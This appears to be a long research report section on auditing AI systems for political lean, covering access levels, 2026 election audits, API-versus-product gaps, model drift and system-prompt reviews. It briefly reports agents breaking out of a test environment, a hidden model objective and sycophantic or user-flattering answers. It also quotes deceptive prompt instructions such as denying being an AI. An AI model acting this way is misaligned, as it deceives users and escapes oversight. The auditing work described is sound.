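The Courier can run this test if it fine-tuned the model through the provider's API and the provider still offers the original, because it can then call both models with either prompt. If the newspaper bought a finished assistant from a software vendor, the vendor may be the only one able to make all four versions. An outside auditor can usually reach only the fine-tuned model with the Courier's prompt. If the base model has open weights and the auditor knows which one it is, the auditor can also run it with a neutral prompt, and with the Courier's system prompt if that has been published.

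*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes a similar division of evidence. A company that deploys someone else's model typically has the logs, system prompts and retrieval stores, while the model's owner has the base model's weights and training data. A regulator who investigates after the event starts with inputs and outputs.

That paper calls the deployer's position "grey-box" access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) instead uses "grey-box" for a partial view of a model's internal workings, and counts deployment details as "outside-the-box" access. Without further explanation, "grey-box" in an audit report may therefore have either meaning. The table follows Casper and colleagues' definitions.

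| Access | What the auditor gets | Use in the Courier's case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Detect a change and measure its lean |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as word probabilities | Detect smaller changes with fewer questions |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity and the ability to fine-tune | Run the model without the Courier's prompt; retrain it |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, deployment details | Trace a lean to articles, instructions or decisions |

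Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access prevents auditors from studying a system's components separately, which the four-version experiment requires. With the fine-tuned model's weights, an auditor could fill in the table's bottom row without relying on the newspaper, and could also examine the model's internal activity. One of the paper's examples is a model that might flatter its users' politics. If nothing in its internal activity distinguishes a conservative user from a liberal one, that is stronger evidence against such flattery than any number of even-handed answers.

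To learn why a model leans, an auditor needs its training data (here, the Courier's articles), because the weights don't show this. The auditor could read the articles to count how many oppose rent control, then retrain the model without those to measure how much of the lean they caused. Logs record what happened on particular dates, including which prompt was in use in March, which articles the software retrieved, and what readers actually asked. Without logs, an auditor who tests in June may clear a product that was slanted in March.

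*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields evidence about the actual system and works whatever is inside it. An auditor who had every document, including the training articles, but could not question the finished assistant would still have to guess which way its answers lean.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how many queries each could make, how much of the audited model it could see, and how large it was. One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Extra queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditors, while seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Another task was to detect when a developer reported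 a model's response to a different input. Auditors that saw only outputs did no better than chance, however many queries they made.

More transcripts and access to the models' internal layers both improved lie detection in four large language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, auditors scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to internal layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Auditors with the fullest access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but averaged only 0.67 on new kinds.

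A lean score, like the gap between groups, is an average of outputs, so an auditor who wants to measure it more precisely should probably ask for more queries before asking for weights. The comparison is loose because the models in that task were tiny classifiers with five inputs. Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to training data or logs, the access that attribution needs most, but they cite an earlier exercise in which a team with weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective and a team with only API access did not.

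Auditors seldom get to choose their level of access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside access to the most advanced models is often limited to an API and depends on the developer's discretion. Access can remain limited even after a serious incident. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions to answer and could not query the main model involved.

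For the four-version experiment, the Courier could run the auditor's questions through all four versions and hand over only the answers, keeping its weights and archive private. The auditor would have to trust that each set of answers came from the version on its label. Camargo proposes that secure hardware sign a record of the model, settings and software that produced an answer. In a trial with a small model, Cai and colleagues found that such hardware reduced throughput by less than 3% under heavy load. A signed record would prove which version had run, but the auditor would still have to judge whether its answers were fair.

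## Audits of products in public use

A deployer that compares versions of its own assistant uses answers generated for that comparison. Members of the public, however, get answers through personal accounts, which may hold months of conversation, and from products that search a daily changing web. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, several teams tried to find out what such products were telling voters.

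### Election questions in people's own accounts

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports preliminary results from a study of 160 ChatGPT users. Researchers recruited them between October 31 and November 3 in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Each participant installed a browser extension that sent ChatGPT political questions from their own account, including where the Senate candidates stood on corporate corruption, how tariffs had affected the country, and whom to vote for if the cost of living mattered most. The extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off.

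Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing the memory setting. ChatGPT's answers vary each time, so even two answers with memory off differ somewhat in slant, and the researchers used that difference as a baseline. The difference between an answer with memory on and one with memory off was larger than this baseline by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the judges' scale.

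Memory also moved the answers towards the participant's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The researchers did not tell ChatGPT how participants had described their politics, so it could only infer this from past conversations. The shift would be hard for a user to notice. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and memory made no substantial difference to sources or tone. The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised.

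An auditor using a clean test account would have missed this effect, because the account would have no history for the memory to use. Averaging scores across borrowed real accounts would also have hidden it, because the opposite shifts for Democrats and Republicans would cancel out. The researchers could see the pattern only because they knew each participant's party.

The design also shows which layer caused the difference. Only the memory setting changed, while the account and the question stayed the same, so the difference must come from memory. This difference may understate the effect of personalisation as a whole, because ChatGPT can often see a user's full name, approximate location and usage data even with memory off. Volunteers may differ from other users, and they could hide any part of an answer before sharing it. The researchers did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed.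 The shift of 0.1 points on a seven-point scale is small, but it occurred in a product whose maker was not trying to tell Democrats and Republicans different things. A deployer that writes its own memory software, as the Courier might, could produce a larger shift or none.

### Partisan sites among the sources

Retrieved sources are easier for outsiders to audit than memory because many products show their links. *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (Novaknown, 2026) reports the results of an audit of seven chatbots that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published through Politico in September 2026. NewsGuard's analysts collected 168 answers to election prompts involving 12 partisan websites that look like local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right. At least one such site was among the sources of 48.2% of the answers, and only one answer identified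 a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, the text named one of these sites as its only source, although more links might follow below it.

The names of these sites reveal little about the political groups behind them. A reader would have to look elsewhere to learn that American Independent Media is behind The Alaska Independent and the Republican-aligned One Nation is behind The Alaska Navigator.

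The rates for individual chatbots ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT (17 of 24 answers) to 29.2% for Grok (7 of 24), a gap that chance would rarely produce. Claude's 50% and Gemini's 41.7% are only two answers apart, which is too close to rank them. Because NewsGuard chose the sites beforehand, the 48.2% may be higher than the rate for the election questions voters usually ask.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often during the period, so a search tool that took no account of politics might have returned the same mix. The percentages measure what readers received, but an auditor would need to know how many relevant articles each side had published before calling the selection biased.

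NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem. Novaknown points out that it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and that Politico did not replicate the audit. A separate test by the American broadcaster NPR gives the finding some support. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, describes sites of unknown origin that ChatGPT cited in its answers about competitive House races. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited such sites in 19 responses, about half of those tested. One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate.

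Google's products, by contrast, avoided promoting these sites, according to Huo. The same sites were available to every company, so what reaches the reader also depends on how each company's software searches and filters. *Inside AI's election news diet* by Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) traces what five models searched for, found and cited when asked about Senate races. An auditor can use such a record to tell whether a partisan site was missing from the search results or the model found it but did not cite it.

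A link does not show how much the source affected the answer. To measure that, an auditor would have to ask the same question with the source removed, which usually only the company that runs the search can do. A chatbot may also cite a dubious site without repeating whatever such sites publish. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint experiment with NewsGuard, popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories spread by foreign states. The AI summaries above search results did worse but also pushed back in most cases.

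Some audits combine several faults in one figure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots, and that 90% of their election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. The 90% figure is a poor measure of political slant, because an answer with a wrong date and an answer that favours one party both count as failures.

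### Large tests that reach only the model

Before the Swedish election of September 2026, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues ran a far larger test (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). They combined 107 policy proposals, mostly from online voter guides, with 77 writing tasks such as speeches, policy briefs and letters to the editor. They worded each combination in a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable way, and sent the resulting 24,717 prompts to each of six models, making 148,302 requests in all. Another model then sorted the texts into five grades, from wholly for the proposal to wholly against it, with a separate category for refusals.

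When prompts were worded neutrally, OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok wrote mostly one-sided text in favour of 50, and it differed most from the other models on migration, crime and gender. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.2 on a scale from −2 to +2, while the other five models averaged about zero. All six models largely complied when told to argue for or against a proposal.

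No model mostly opposed any proposal under neutral wording, which may be partly due to the prompts. The researchers' example of a neutral prompt is a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and a model that follows it will argue in favour. They also had not yet finished checking the automatic grades against human ones.

Bruinsma and colleagues also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but none was significantly closer to one party than to another after correction for multiple comparisons. The measure may favour moderate parties because it codes a party's position as 1 or 2 points for or against a proposal, never as zero. A model that always wrote perfectly balanced text would be 1 point away from a party that mildly agreed and 2 points away from one that fully agreed,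 so it would look closest to whichever party held the mildest positions.

Chalmers University of Technology's press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study that tested models through OpenRouter's API, although the release's title refers to chatbots. Each request contained a single prompt and no earlier conversation. Bruinsma acknowledges in the release that the team examined the models in isolation and that regular users bring their history with them. The results therefore describe the base models as providers serve them to developers, without anything that ChatGPT or a newspaper's assistant adds.

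A Washington Post test from June 2026 is also about models, but it includes a product from an openly political deployer, the social network Gab, which has instructed its assistant Arya to take conservative positions. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports how the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots answered questions from a set of more than two dozen political questions designed by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) lists the six chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Arya.

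The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question, while Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Schaul found that even models marketed as conservative, including Grok, cited left-leaning arguments more often on average. The Washington Post discloses a content partnership with OpenAI. *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* (Schorr, 2026) summarises the result by saying that all the chatbots tested leaned left.

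Arya's answers reflect both its base model's tendencies and Gab's instructions. Comparing them with the other five products' answers does not separate the two influences. A product could lean left in such a test even if its deployer had moved it far to the right.

The Post found that OpenAI's models gave one-sided answers, while the Swedish team found that they wrote mostly balanced texts. The two tests used different languages and model versions, and the Post asked questions about political controversies, whereas the Swedish team requested pieces of writing. The contrast suggests that a lean score depends on the type of question as well as the model.

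### API and product compared

Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the research studio Convovo used an API to ask two models, with web search, whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races. Convovo told the models to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

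The Princeton results partly support this, since ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate to the participants. But the participants' questions did not forbid hedging, so the wording may explain the difference just as well as the product does. Forbidding hedges can reveal a preference in the model that rarely appears in ordinary use. This can also matter to a deployer, because a newspaper that tells its assistant to give short, direct answers is using an instruction similar to Convovo's wording, and the assistant may hedge less than ChatGPT usually does.

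The cleanest way to settle such a dispute is to send identical questions to the API and the website. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) did this for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They submitted each question to both within seconds, opened a new chat every time, and switched off memory and, where possible, web search. The questions came from nine standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, social bias and sycophancy (a tendency to side with the user).

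On average, the API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher, and their results varied less between repeated runs. The largest gap was in sycophancy. The researchers gave the models two versions of each personal dispute, with the moral roles reversed, and counted how often a model sided with the person asking both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 28 percentage points more often on the website than through the API. An assistant that agrees with whoever is asking could also tell a landlord and a tenant different things about rents, although none of the nine tests measured political lean.

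Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the product. They added system prompts that others had published as the chatbots' own, which made the API about as inconsistent as the websites but left the average accuracy gap almost unchanged (6.4 points, down from 6.5, ignoring direction). Changing the settings for randomness and reasoning did not reliably close the gap either. The companies might also serve different versions of a model through the API and the website, which the researchers could not check. Their comparison therefore measures the combined effect of everything between the API and the screen, and does not identify which layer is responsible.

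A chat product can behave better or worse than the API version of the same model, so an auditor cannot correct an API result by subtracting a fixed amount. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two ChatGPT models, using both the API and the chat interface. An AI played a user drawn to delusions or to conspiracy theories about vaccines, UFOs or weather control, and two research assistants graded every reply. GPT-4o produced nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or agreement with a delusion, through the API as in the chat interface. GPT-5 did somewhat worse in the chat interface. These differences appeared even though OpenAI offers both API versions specifically for evaluating the chat models. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations per condition and the graders agreed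 only moderately.

Two smaller comparisons also found differences between answers from the API and those from the public interface. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports that seven models answered psychological questionnaires with less hostility through the API than through the interface, although its authors expected the interface's safety restrictions to have the opposite effect. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) compared replies to health questions from ChatGPT and the API, with the API's settings matched to ChatGPT's as closely as possible. GPT-5.4 on the website still began every reply with a short preamble that the API's replies lacked.

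| Audit | What it tested | Layer it could identify |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Information Technology Policy | ChatGPT in users' own accounts | Memory |
| NewsGuard, reported by Novaknown | Seven finished chatbots | Retrieved sources, but not their effect on the wording |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Six models through an API | Base model as served to developers |
| Schaul | The models behind six chatbots | None for Arya, where base model and instructions are combined |
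| Convovo, reported by Bot Mutiny | Two models through APIs, with web search | Base model and search together |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven systems through both routes | Everything between API and screen, as one block |

Auditors prefer APIs largely because testing through websites is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the websites or triggering their bot defences. At that rate, one account running continuously would need about three weeks to answer the 24,717 prompts that each model received in the Swedish study. Providers' terms may also forbid automated use of their websites. A sensible approach is to search for slanted topics through the API and then check the most important ones in the product.

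### Few audits of third-party products

Almost all of these audits cover chatbots from companies that train their own models. Audits of third-party products are rare, and Arya is the nearest example for political content. NewsGuard's sample also included Microsoft's Copilot and the search service Perplexity, which both use other companies' models, but NewsGuard counted their citations without comparing either product with an unmodified base model. None of these audits covers an ordinary white-labelled assistant, such as a newspaper's question box or a bank's help desk.

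In a 2025 study of dialect bias in Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, cited by Kirgis and colleagues, Harvey and colleagues also built their own version of the assistant on GPT-4o mini and compared the two. An auditor of the Courier could likewise build an assistant from a likely base model, the newspaper's public articles and a plausible prompt. Comparing it with the Courier's would show whether an ordinary assistant of this kind gives similar answers. The comparison would not show that the newspaper caused any difference, because a wrong guess about the model or the prompt could also cause one.

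The Princeton method transfers more easily. Subscribers could install an extension that asks the assistant the same questions about rents through their own accounts, and the auditor could compare its answers to tenants and landlords. If users can't turn the product's memory off, a new account could provide the comparison, as long as the two accounts don't differ in anything else the newspaper's software uses. If the newspaper's terms of use allow it, this audit would need volunteers and some money but not the newspaper's cooperation.

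### How long a result stays true

An audit's findings may not hold after the test dates, because the provider can change the underlying model at any time. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured how results changed over a year. Models from five providers read a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's university and in the founder's name, which signalled gender and origin. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, using 248,400 API calls in total.

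Only one of the four models in the first round was still available in the same way a year later. It was the version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 dated April 14, 2025. Developers use dated versions so that the model will stay fixed. Facchini sent this version exactly the same prompts again. Founders from elite universities received larger investments in both years, but their advantage fell from *d* = 0.47 in 2025 to 0.37 in 2026. The advantage for French names over white American ones fell from 0.30 to zero.

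Taken together, the nine effects Facchini tracked differed between the two years by more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.005). No single effect passed the strictest test, which accounts for the small number of names and for testing nine effects at once. Four of the nine, including the two above, changed at least four times as much over the year as over the following five weeks, so ordinary variation between runs is a less likely explanation. Because there is no record of which model produced the 2025 answers, Facchini can show that the same name returned a different pattern, but not whether OpenAI changed the model, its filters or the computers that ran it.

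DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite and other universities at rates 7 percentage points apart, and gave the elite ones about €30,000 more when it invested. In its successor a year later, the gap in amounts had shrunk to about €9,000, but the gap in funding rates had grown to 33 percentage points. An auditor who rechecked only the amounts would have reported an improvement and missed the wider gap in funding rates.

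Facchini also read the terms and documentation of the five providers and of Together AI, a company that hosts DeepSeek's models. Their stated notice periods for retiring a generally available model ranged from none at Google to six months at OpenAI and Mistral. In the two cases where Facchini could compare stated and actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months instead of six. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would shut down the dated version of GPT-4.1 in January 2027. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned a dated version of GPT-4.1 in their economics experiments, so their baseline will probably become unavailable too.

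Some model changes come with no notice. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed this in a changelog but not in the model's responses. OpenAI warns in its documentation that infrastructure changes, a few times a year, can alter the output of an unchanged model. Anthropic promises to keep its dated versions fixed, but the promise does not cover safety filters, routing or default settings. None of the contracts that Facchini read guarantees a stable model.

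### From investment decisions to opinions

The investment figures do not apply to political answers. A shrinking advantage for elite universities, for example, does not show whether a bias on rent control would also shrink, or by how much. However, providers control the models in both cases. An auditor of political answers calls the same models by the same names, under the same contracts, and gets just as little warning of changes. A filter or default setting that changes decisions about founders could also change answers about rent control.

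The closest evidence on opinions comes from Kirgis and colleagues, who tested one API version of ChatGPT twice in conversations about delusions and conspiracy theories. Its behaviour reversed completely in the two months between tests. The study covers only one endpoint, but its conversations concern what people believe.

Facchini also found that founders from elite universities had an advantage in all 16 runs of the main pitch, across every provider and date. Facchini attributes this to the models learning from similar data, which reflect what investors have rewarded in the past. A political lean that came from training data might also persist, but providers deliberately adjust political behaviour, under public pressure and according to documents they revise, as OpenAI did in October 2026. A result about political lean may therefore go out of date sooner than one about start-up founders,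 though nobody has yet run the same political audit for long enough to show this.

As a political counterpart to the DeepSeek case, suppose an auditor counts how often an assistant recommends a candidate, and the provider then trains it not to. The count falls to zero, but the assistant may still favour one side through the facts it chooses. The Princeton researchers think ChatGPT's answers were slanted in this way. A repeat audit needs the original measure, so that the results are comparable, and at least one other, in case the slant now appears in a different part of the answers.

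Findings about retrieved sources probably go out of date fastest. The Alaska Independent registered its website on May 30, 2026, less than four months before NewsGuard published its audit. An audit of the same chatbots before then could not have found the site among their sources, so the results could differ even if no company had changed its model.

### Version records and triggers for a new audit

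Facchini proposes that auditors test a property across a provider's successive models instead of certifying one of them. Providers would state in every response which model produced it, and deployers would keep that record. Auditors would run a new audit after an event that changes the model, such as a retirement notice, a redirect to another model or a change in the technical fingerprint that some providers attach to responses. A yearly audit could come months too late or repeat a test when nothing has changed.

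These measures would have caught Google's switch of Gemini models, but they would not catch every change. In Facchini's data, Claude Fable 5.1 favoured elite founders more strongly in October 2026 (*d* = 0.88) than five weeks earlier (0.71), although the model name in its responses was the same. Facchini ran each comparison only once and cannot say whether this was a lasting change or noise. Either way, a deployer that waited for an announcement would not have known to look. Deployers could cover unannounced changes by asking a small set of fixed questions every month and checking the answers with a permutation test.

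A provider's version record also covers only the provider's part of the product. If the Courier rewrites its prompt, trains on another year of leading articles or lets the assistant search a second archive, the model's name in the record may stay the same while readers get different answers. The newspaper would need to keep its own dated copies of the prompt, the training files and the list of searchable articles, and should ask the audit questions again whenever any of them changes.

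## Reviews of system prompts and surveys of users

Scoring a product's answers shows how it behaves on the questions the auditor asked. An auditor with the system prompt can also read the deployer's instructions to the model, including those for situations no test covered. Reading the prompt also makes it easier to establish who is responsible for the product's behavior, because a person wrote each instruction.

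*AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), short for Artificial Intelligence System Prompt Assurance, reviewed the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products to check whether the instructions serve users. Most research on prompt security instead tries to protect prompts from hostile users.

### Marking a prompt sentence by sentence

Few companies share their system prompts, so Lin and colleagues took 88 from six public collections on GitHub, which contain both official releases and leaks. Of these, 37 belong to general chatbots, 25 to coding assistants, 9 to agents, 5 to search and research tools, and 12 to specialised products such as Notion AI.

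The reviewers picked out passages, usually single sentences, and marked each as protective (+1) or problematic (−1) on one or more of eight dimensions. Lin and colleagues tie each dimension to articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The examples below paraphrase instructions from real prompts.

| Dimension | Marked protective | Marked problematic |
|---|---|---|
| Identity transparency | Never imply having a human body | Never admit to being an AI language model |
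| Truthfulness and information integrity | Never make things up | Skip commands that make no sense and don't tell the user |
| Privacy and data protection | Warn users when others will see their data | Work the user's details into replies without explanation |
| Tool and action safety | Never suggest harmful commands | Assume a command worked if no output appears |
| User agency and manipulation | Do only what the user asked | Steer the conversation elsewhere unasked |
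| Unsafe request handling | Put safety rules ahead of requests | Enforce no additional content policies |
| Harm prevention and user safety | Respond to a user's distress | Refuse to discuss emotional topics or offer support |
| Fairness, inclusion and neutrality | Adapt the tone but stay polite and neutral | Feel free to say anything, even if it offends |

Claude Opus 4.6 first read each prompt once per dimension and proposed passages to mark. It was instructed to include doubtful ones. Six trained annotators accepted, changed or rejected its proposals and added passages it had missed. Three experts then reviewed the remaining marks, and a passage stayed marked as problematic only if all three agreed. Lin and colleagues chose this stricter rule because a wrong mark could unfairly damage a product's reputation. Their count of problematic instructions is therefore more likely to be too low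 than too high by the experts' own standard.

There is little evidence that the marks are reliable. Before starting, the six annotators all labelled the same 20 passages, and agreement between pairs averaged 0.933. But only 3% of the final marks are "problematic", so 20 passages with the same mix would probably include one at most, and annotators could agree almost perfectly without showing that they can recognise a bad instruction. Lin and colleagues give no figure for agreement between the annotators and Claude, such as the share of its proposals they rejected. The annotators also saw Claude's label and reasons before deciding, which may have swayed them, as the agent's advice swayed the analysts in Anthropic's trial.

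### What the 88 prompts contained

All but one of the products (98.9%) had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 (23.9%) had one in every dimension. Thirty-four products (38.6%) had at least one instruction that works against users' interests, often in the same prompt as protective ones.

The abstract reports 3,249 reviewed instructions, but the results section reports 2,420 marks (2,346 protective and 74 problematic) on 1,818 passages. The larger number may include proposals that the reviewers later rejected. It does not affect the percentages of products.

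The share of products with a problematic instruction peaked at 67% in early 2025, fell to 19% by the third quarter and rose to 29% in the fourth. Between 2024 and the end of 2025, the average number of protective instructions grew from 15.0 to 38.4. Prompts grew even faster, from about 9,000 characters to over 30,000, so the number of protective instructions per thousand characters fell from about 1.7 to 1.3 or less.

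A raw count of protective instructions also favours companies that write long prompts. Anthropic came first, with an average of 62.3 protective and 0.1 problematic instructions per product, and Venice did worst, with 2.0 and 3.0. The Courier's prompt has only a few sentences, so it could never reach 62, however fair it was. Because an Anthropic model proposed the marks, a second model from another company would have been a useful check on the ranking.

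The dimensions most relevant to opinion influence are user agency and neutrality. User agency had the highest rate of problematic instructions, at 18.2% of products. Lin and colleagues attribute this largely to agents and coding assistants that carry out plans without asking for confirmation, so the figure does not measure how many products try to persuade people.

The neutrality dimension covers partisan distortion along with discrimination and stereotyping. However, its published examples are about manners, and an assistant can be polite while arguing against rent caps. The problematic privacy example may matter more for opinion. It tells the model to use a person's details subtly and never reveal that it is doing so. In a product with memory, this would hide the kind of personalisation that the Princeton researchers measured in ChatGPT.

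The method also excludes "core logic", the instructions a product needs to do its job. Lin and colleagues treat these as design decisions and mark only the ethical or safety clauses attached to them. A reviewer could count Gab's instruction that its assistant Arya take conservative positions as core logic, along with the Courier's instruction that its assistant rely on the Courier's own reporting. The review could then miss the instructions that most influence opinion.

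### When raters disagree about neutrality

The experts set aside 29 passages from 15 products as a grey area. Some told the assistant to pass as human or to discourage users from ending a conversation, and some let users switch off the assistant's defaults. Others set politically charged or unrestricted content policies, including instructions to avoid "woke" answers. Lin and colleagues see these policies as deliberate attempts to make a product stand out that also weaken its protections against harm and unfairness.

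One passage in this group describes an assistant that can argue "for or against any position on the political spectrum", even an extreme one, within ethical limits. By contrast, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which sets out a flowchart for judging whether answers are neutral, counts arguing a side on request as neutral and refusing to do so as a failure. By that standard, the instruction would help the Courier's assistant pass, because the assistant would write speeches both for and against the rent cap.

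Raters can also disagree about how to apply the same text. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a White House budget office memo on buying AI, carries out an executive order against "woke AI". Under the memo, developers must not intentionally build ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. If a system prompt tells the model to avoid "woke" answers, one rater could treat the instruction as a safeguard against such judgments, while another could treat it as an ideological judgment hidden from users.

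A review should state its standard of neutrality alongside its scores, and include the disputed passages with the reasons on each side. Otherwise a company could choose a reviewer whose definition of neutrality suits its product.

### What the text of a prompt leaves out

The collected prompts may not match what the products use. The collections' maintainers told Lin and colleagues that they extract each prompt several times in separate chats, since a model is unlikely to make up the same instructions every time. This helps catch invented text, but it can't reveal a passage that is missing from every extraction.

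Lin and colleagues also looked for the same product in the other collections and found a match for 50 of the 88 prompts. They measured how similar the two versions were:

overlap = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both versions

The overlap exceeded 70% for 22 of the 50 prompts with a match. A low overlap does not prove that a prompt is fake, because copies can differ in how much they include. One copy of the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 has 102,000 characters, and another, which includes full descriptions of the model's tools, has 237,000. Even if the longer copy contained all of the shorter one, the overlap would be only 60%. One collector may also have copied from another, so a high overlap does not prove that a prompt is authentic. For the 38 prompts without a match, the only check was the maintainers' own.

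Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably over-represents products whose prompts are easy to extract. They also count successive versions of one chatbot as separate products, and their 37 chatbots come from just 13 named product lines. The sample includes no newspaper question boxes or bank help desks, so the 38.6% is a poor estimate for white-labelled assistants.

Even a deployer that hands over its whole prompt may not have all the instructions the model receives. Willison (2025) reports that GPT-5 seems to have a hidden system prompt when developers use it through the API, separate from the one they write.

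An instruction may also have little effect, so a protective mark records only what the deployer asked for. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that adding the Political Compass test's official disclaimer did not consistently make models more neutral. For some combinations of model and political persona, the disclaimer had a trivial effect or even made the model less neutral.

A slant from fine-tuning leaves no trace in the prompt. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) shows how much training can change a model without any edit to its instructions. The paper compared a language model before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, and tracked five patterns of internal activity linked to political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. Before the training, one of the patterns appeared in response to six of 84 test prompts, on subjects as different as abortion and a healthy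 breakfast. Afterwards, none of the five appeared for any of the 84. This was general training by a provider, but a deployer's fine-tuning is just as invisible to someone who reads only the prompt. A review of the Courier's prompt could give it a perfect score even if the model had learned a slant against rent caps from old leading articles.

### What users know and want

*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) surveyed 109 people about system prompts. The participants came from 19 countries, more than half of them from Britain and the United States. All spoke fluent English, had used conversational AI and were paid through the research platform Prolific. About 44% used AI at least once a day, so the sample probably has more experience with AI than the general public.

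Of the participants surveyed, 11.9% said they had not known that system prompts existed, 43.1% said they had known, and 45% said they had suspected something of the kind. The question came after an explanation of system prompts, so some participants may have "suspected" them only in hindsight.

The researchers then asked participants whether they wanted insight into system prompts, and they could answer "yes", "depends" or "no". Of the participants, 67.9% answered "yes" and 21.1% answered "depends", often on how sensitive the task was. Lin and colleagues cite this survey as showing that nearly 90% of users demand greater transparency, but that figure includes everyone who answered "depends". They also say that over 70% named trust as the central reason, but participants could select as many reasons as they wanted and chose about five on average.

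The 67.9% figure comes from 109 people who were not randomly sampled. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. Participants had also just read examples from real prompts, including an instruction to Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, which may have raised their interest.

When participants divided 100 points among ten possible risks of system prompts, they gave the most (16.4 on average) to the risk that prompts favour certain viewpoints. One participant said they would be "very curious to know if ideological shaping was occurring" in answers about politics or similar subjects. But participants also saw reducing bias as a main benefit of system prompts, so they did not simply want companies to stop writing them.

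When asked what they would like to see at various moments, participants chose the complete prompt in 27% of cases and a summary in 23%. Popular moments were the first use of a product and after an update. While 78.9% wanted some influence over the prompt, only 8.3% wanted to edit it without restriction. Neumann and colleagues recorded stated preferences and did not observe whether anyone would read a prompt. Even if few of the Courier's readers read a published prompt, publication could still help the journalists and researchers who would.

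### Publishing prompts or reviewing them in confidence

Deployers have reasons to keep system prompts secret, since a published prompt can help attackers get around its safeguards and help competitors copy the product. Neumann and colleagues asked participants which of eight arguments for secrecy they considered valid. Security risks were accepted by 72.5% of participants, potential misuse by 57%, and the argument that opponents could use published statements of values to accuse a product of political bias by 40%. Most participants still wanted some transparency.

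Lin and colleagues propose confidential review as a compromise. Before release, a deployer would submit its prompt to independent auditors, who would check it for manipulation, conflicts of interest, missing safeguards and unfairness. The deployer could receive a public certificate if the prompt met the standard, and would otherwise receive a detailed report with advice on fixing it. Deployers would learn of bad instructions before users encountered them, and might welcome the protection, given that a Shanghai court has sentenced two developers to prison over prompts they wrote.

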